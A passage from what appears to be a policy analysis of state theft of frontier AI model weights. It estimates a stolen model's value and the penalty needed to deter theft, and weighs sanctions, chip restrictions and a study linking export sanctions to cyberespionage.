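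Both companies have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model, partly to improve security, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Isolating networks and vetting suppliers will probably take much longer than six weeks.

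### What a stolen copy would be worth

Developers rarely publish what a model cost to train. The research group Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and Amodei said the same year that models costing about that much were already in training. A thief avoids paying for both the final training run and the many experiments that developers run beforehand.

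A government may care more about the time a theft saves than the money. In the spring of 2026 a think-tank memo, IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, cited a British government assessment that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months and that leading Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind the American frontier. On those figures, a successful theft would close a gap of two doublings at once. The gap has probably changed since. Kimi K3 narrowed it in July, and the November rule on overseas computing may widen it again.

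Distillation already gives Chinese companies part of what they would gain from theft. In a policy statement on open-weight models, Anthropic said distillation could bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Anthropic wants the government to stop distillation, so it has an interest in stressing how well the technique works. But if Anthropic is right, stealing the weights of a released model would move a Chinese developer ahead by only those few months.

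Outsiders can query a released model but not an unreleased one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had trained a stronger model that it did not intend to release. The Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) noted that a thief could also run a stolen model without supervision and get around its safety mechanisms.

The most alarming possibility is that a state could use a stolen model to decrypt years of another country's messages, which intelligence agencies already store in the hope of reading later. According to Mehta, American officials disclosed in late 2026 that both companies had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. A stolen model might be able to find the same methods again, but nobody has said publicly whether the weights alone would be enough.

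Several things reduce the gain:

- **Computing power.** The weights are useless without chips to run them. A few dozen chips might be enough for a team of hackers, but a commercial service with millions of users would need many thousands.
- **Missing know-how.** The thief may lack the software that runs the model efficiently, and it would find the model harder to improve without knowing how the developer trained it. This is a modest obstacle for Chinese companies, which have strong engineers. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in its own training method, not to copying.
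- **Age.** The thief's own models soon catch up with the stolen one, and by then the American frontier has moved on.

The estimates below quantify this roughly, using illustrative figures and guessed percentages. The low one starts from a single $1 billion training run. The high one is based on the assumption that a government values each month at the frontier at $5 billion, or $60 billion a year, which is about a quarter of China's official defence budget for 2025. Eight months would then be worth $40 billion if the lead stayed constant.

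| | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value before any limits | $1 billion | $40 billion |
| Share the thief can use with its chips | 50% | 50% |
| Share left after missing know-how | 80% | 80% |
| Share its own models would not soon provide | 50% | 50% |
| Gain | $200 million | $8 billion |

The 50% in the fourth row reflects a lead that shrinks steadily to nothing over eight months, so the thief gets half of it on average. The expense of the break-in hardly matters, since RAND's framework assumes a budget of up to about $10 million for an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service.

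### The break-even penalty

If a state is certain to be blamed, the penalty that exactly offsets its gain is C = G ÷ q, where G is the gain and q is the chance that the penalty follows.

| Chance of the penalty | Gain of $200 million | Gain of $8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $400 million | $16 billion |
| 0.1 | $2 billion | $80 billion |

Most past penalties cost the accused state almost nothing. The main exception is the 2021 limits on Russian government debt. Yields jumped on the first day but fell back within days. If the jump had lasted, Russia would have paid an extra $92.5 million a year on the bonds it sold in 2021, or $925 million in total, before discounting, if they were all ten-year bonds. The true cost was probably a small fraction of that. A $925 million penalty would be enough to deter the low-gain theft if the thief thought the penalty 50% likely, but not if it thought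 the penalty 10% likely.

The 2018 tariffs on China were the only penalty on the scale of the high estimate, at up to $32.5 billion a year in duties. But American importers paid those duties, and China could not have avoided the tariffs by giving up hacking.

For a penalty large enough to matter, 0.1 seems to fit the record better than 0.5. Governments blamed a state in six of the seven cases, and only the SolarWinds package included a measure aimed at the state's own finances. No such measure followed any of the three cases in which the United States formally accused China. Even p may be less than 1, because a government that knows who was responsible may not accuse them publicly. The Obama administration, for example, never formally accused China of taking the personnel records.

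Better security would reduce the penalty needed. Suppose stronger defences stopped nine attempts in ten, and the victim's government blamed the thief even for failed attempts. In the high estimate, the expected gain would fall from $8 billion to $800 million, and the break-even penalty, at a 50% chance of incurring it, from $16 billion to $1.6 billion. No government has yet shown that it would impose even the smaller penalty for hacking, but that amount is within the range of ordinary trade measures.

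### Nobody can take the copy back

Spies can keep a copy of any file they steal. But much of what Chinese army hackers took from American companies before 2014 was useful only for a particular deal or lawsuit, and a company that received stolen designs still had to build a factory to use them. A trained model is already a working product. The thief can use it as soon as they have the chips and software to run it, and can make as many copies as they like.

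A penalty can punish the theft or make the model harder to use, but it cannot undo the loss. The thief's government could promise to delete the weights, but inspectors could not rule out a hidden copy. That removes a common way of ending a dispute, in which one side returns what it took and the other lifts its sanctions. The thief could also pass the weights to an ally or publish them, after which restrictions on the thief would do little to limit their use.

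Delay also makes restrictions on use less valuable. In the example above, the advantage shrinks steadily to zero over eight months. After four months, roughly the time the United States took to penalise Russia for SolarWinds, three quarters of the total benefit would be gone, so a restriction imposed then could take away at most the remaining quarter.

Stolen models soon become outdated, so a state that relies on theft to stay at the frontier has to steal again every few months, which gives the victim some leverage. A penalty that comes too late to prevent the first theft might still deter the second, provided the victim's government offers to lift it if the thefts stop. Using penalties this way would fit the record better than expecting them to recover what the thief has already taken.

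But the benefit might last longer than the example assumes. The thief could use the stolen model to help develop its own next models and keep that progress after the stolen one was out of date. Axios reported that Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to carry out AI research was accelerating. If a few months with a better model led to a lasting improvement, even the high estimate could be far too low.

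### Why a thief might expect another light penalty

A state planning such a theft would have good reason to expect the same treatment as in past cases. Copying weights is espionage, which has usually drawn milder penalties than sabotage. American officials reportedly shelved sanctions on the MSS over Salt Typhoon, even though Trump was reportedly among the hackers' targets. They might not sacrifice a trade truce to punish the theft of a company's weights.

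Such penalties are even less likely to deter the theft of model weights, because the gain would be larger. The SVR returned to hacking technology suppliers within weeks of the 2021 penalties, when it probably stood to gain more email and access. A state that accepted those penalties for that gain would need to face much heavier ones to forgo stealing a frontier model.

The nearest American precedent for stolen AI technology also suggests a light penalty. The October 2026 sanctions over Google's trade secrets targeted a start-up and its investors. If the MSS used a contractor or a recruited employee to take weights, US officials could sanction the contractor or charge the employee and truthfully say they had responded, while the ministry kept the model.

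### Whether governments would treat it as a strategic attack

The best reply is that past cases are a poor guide because none involved anything as important as AI weights. Governments can respond quickly to an act they consider outrageous. More than 20 governments expelled Russian diplomats within weeks of the Salisbury poisoning. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine. A penalty on that scale would exceed every figure in the break-even table, though a freeze is not a permanent loss.

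A frontier model that can find weaknesses in software or break encryption has obvious military uses. A government might decide that stealing it was more like stealing a weapon than reading a minister's email. The usual excuse that everyone spies might also be less persuasive, because leading Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, so the United States has less need to steal them.

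But a penalty deters only a thief who expects it, and no government appears to have said publicly what it would do about stolen weights. IAPS complained of the same vagueness about distillation and urged the White House to name the legal powers it would use. A threat of penalties as severe as those of 2022 would also be hard to believe. Those penalties followed an invasion, whereas a theft of weights might harm nobody for months, and officials would first have to convince allies that it had happened.

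The larger problem is that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it has already done over much smaller disputes. The United States could freeze the hundreds of billions of dollars of US government debt that China holds, but that would make other foreign lenders wonder whether their own holdings were safe. Military action against a nuclear-armed state over copied files is even less credible. A covert attack on the data centre running the stolen model might be more realistic, but the thief could run another copy elsewhere.

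Even a small chance of an extreme response might still make a leader hesitate. In the inequality, a 1% chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion, but many governments would fear the 1% chance more. An ambiguous threat could therefore be more effective than the table suggests. However, each mild response to a serious intrusion weakens this deterrence, because it gives the thief reason to think an extreme one less likely.

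### What the 2015 threat can and cannot support

Defenders of penalties can point out that in 2015 an agreement came weeks after a mere threat to sanction large companies with customers abroad. A similar threat today could name Alibaba, which has much more to lose abroad than a hacking contractor in Sichuan.

Fedasiuk argues that the United States already has the legal powers to sanction Chinese AI companies that commit industrial-scale fraud, and should be prepared to use them. It could use the same powers to threaten sanctions over stolen weights. That threat would be more believable than one against China's reserves, and would put pressure on companies that the Chinese government wants to succeed.

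However, the precedent is weaker for weights than for trade secrets. If American pressure helped at all, it mainly reduced the number of intrusions. Fewer intrusions into steelmakers and chemical companies mean fewer stolen secrets, but a state that wants a frontier model needs only one successful intrusion. A fall from 50 attempts to five might make no difference if the five were better executed.

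Chinese officials also know that the United States never carried out the 2015 threat, and they have since found that they can retaliate strongly with rare earths. The sanctions would now also hurt American customers. Fedasiuk notes that many software engineers rely on Chinese models and oppose restrictions on them. A president who announced sanctions on Alibaba or Moonshot would face their complaints.

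### Restricting the chips

Chip restrictions could hurt the thief more than an asset freeze would, and they are the only penalty considered here that also limits what the thief can do with the weights. In the high estimate, halving the chips available for the stolen model would cut the gain from $8 billion to $4 billion. The thief would also lose computing power for its own models, and that loss might be larger.

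The United States has already used much of this leverage. It restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and since November 2026 it has also restricted the supply of computing from many overseas data centres. As with the sanctions on North Korea, new restrictions could take away only what earlier ones had left, and China has no reason to avoid a theft to keep chips it already can't get. To use chips as a deterrent, the United States might first have to allow more sales so that it had something to withdraw, but many officials would see that as giving up a military advantage for a promise.

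Some chips also get past the existing controls. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, according to IAPS. The uses that worry governments most also need the fewest chips. A shortage might keep a stolen model from serving millions of customers, but an intelligence agency could still run it to search for flaws in American software.

Restrictions harm the country that imposes them in ways beyond lost sales. RUSI's *Strategic Access, Strategic Pressure* argues that they push the target to build its own technology, which is harder for Western agencies to observe or break into. Its example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and might have been impossible if Iran had not used Siemens and Microsoft products. The article recommends giving up such access only when a sanction clearly weakens an important target. A sanction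 that stopped the use of a stolen frontier model might meet that test, but a symbolic addition to the Entity List would not.

A shortage of chips can also make theft more attractive, because training a frontier model takes far more computing than a small team needs to run a copy. Suppose new restrictions halved the thief's use of a stolen model but also slowed its own research, leaving it 16 months behind instead of eight. In the high estimate, the gain from theft would return to $8 billion, so the restrictions would not have reduced the incentive to steal.

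Blocking distillation may have a similar effect. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report acknowledged that closing off other ways to extract a model's abilities makes stealing its weights comparatively more attractive. Developers can still block distillation, but they need to protect their weights better at the same time.

### Export sanctions and later spying

There is some statistical evidence for this worry. In *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, Yoo and Lee (2026) found that countries under export sanctions were more likely to spy on the countries that had imposed them. Their main model, with 711,044 observations, accounts for effects common to all countries in a given year, such as the spread of the internet. In that model, export sanctions were associated with about 153% more known espionage incidents.

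The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 20% to more than 400% more incidents. Yoo and Lee got a smaller increase, about 96%, with a different dataset that also includes data theft by people not working for a state. The estimated effect was an increase in all six versions of the model.

Yoo and Lee's account of China fits the argument that restrictions encourage theft. After the United States tightened its controls on advanced semiconductors in 2022, the Chinese group APT41 reportedly stepped up its attacks on American chip companies. But recorded Chinese espionage fell in 2016, after the agreement between Obama and Xi, and Yoo and Lee accept that the agreement may have caused the fall.

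Even a moderate increase in attempts would matter for weights. If a state would normally make two serious attempts to steal them, each with a 10% chance of success, it would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. If restrictions raised the number of attempts to five, in line with the main estimate, that chance would rise to 41%.

That example assumes that the sanctions caused the spying, which the study can't establish. Governments tend to restrict exports to countries they distrust, and those countries have other reasons to spy on them. Yoo and Lee accounted for whether two countries were strategic rivals, and rivalry was a far stronger predictor than sanctions. But they recorded rivalry only as present or absent, so a worsening rivalry could still have led to both new sanctions and more spying.

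The two-stage method first predicts sanctions from earlier sanctions, trade dependence and voting at the United Nations. This works only if those factors affect spying solely through sanctions, but countries that vote against each other at the UN may well spy on each other more regardless of sanctions. The model also lacks a separate baseline for each pair of countries, so part of the result may come from lasting differences between pairs rather than from changes after sanctions began.

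The study is also limited because its measure of sanctions covers export restrictions in general rather than controls on technology. It dates American export sanctions on China only from 2017, although the United States had restricted many sensitive exports to China long before that. The study therefore gives only indirect evidence about advanced chips, and none about weights.

Yoo and Lee also did not test restrictions that a government had promised to lift if the spying stopped. Most export controls stay in place whatever the target's hackers do, so the target gives up nothing by continuing to spy. A conditional restriction could give the target a reason not to steal, because it would risk losing chips, and a reason not to steal again after a theft, because it could get them back. But the target would have to believe both the threat and the offer, and the United States has so far not made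 imposing or lifting its main chip controls depend on hacking.
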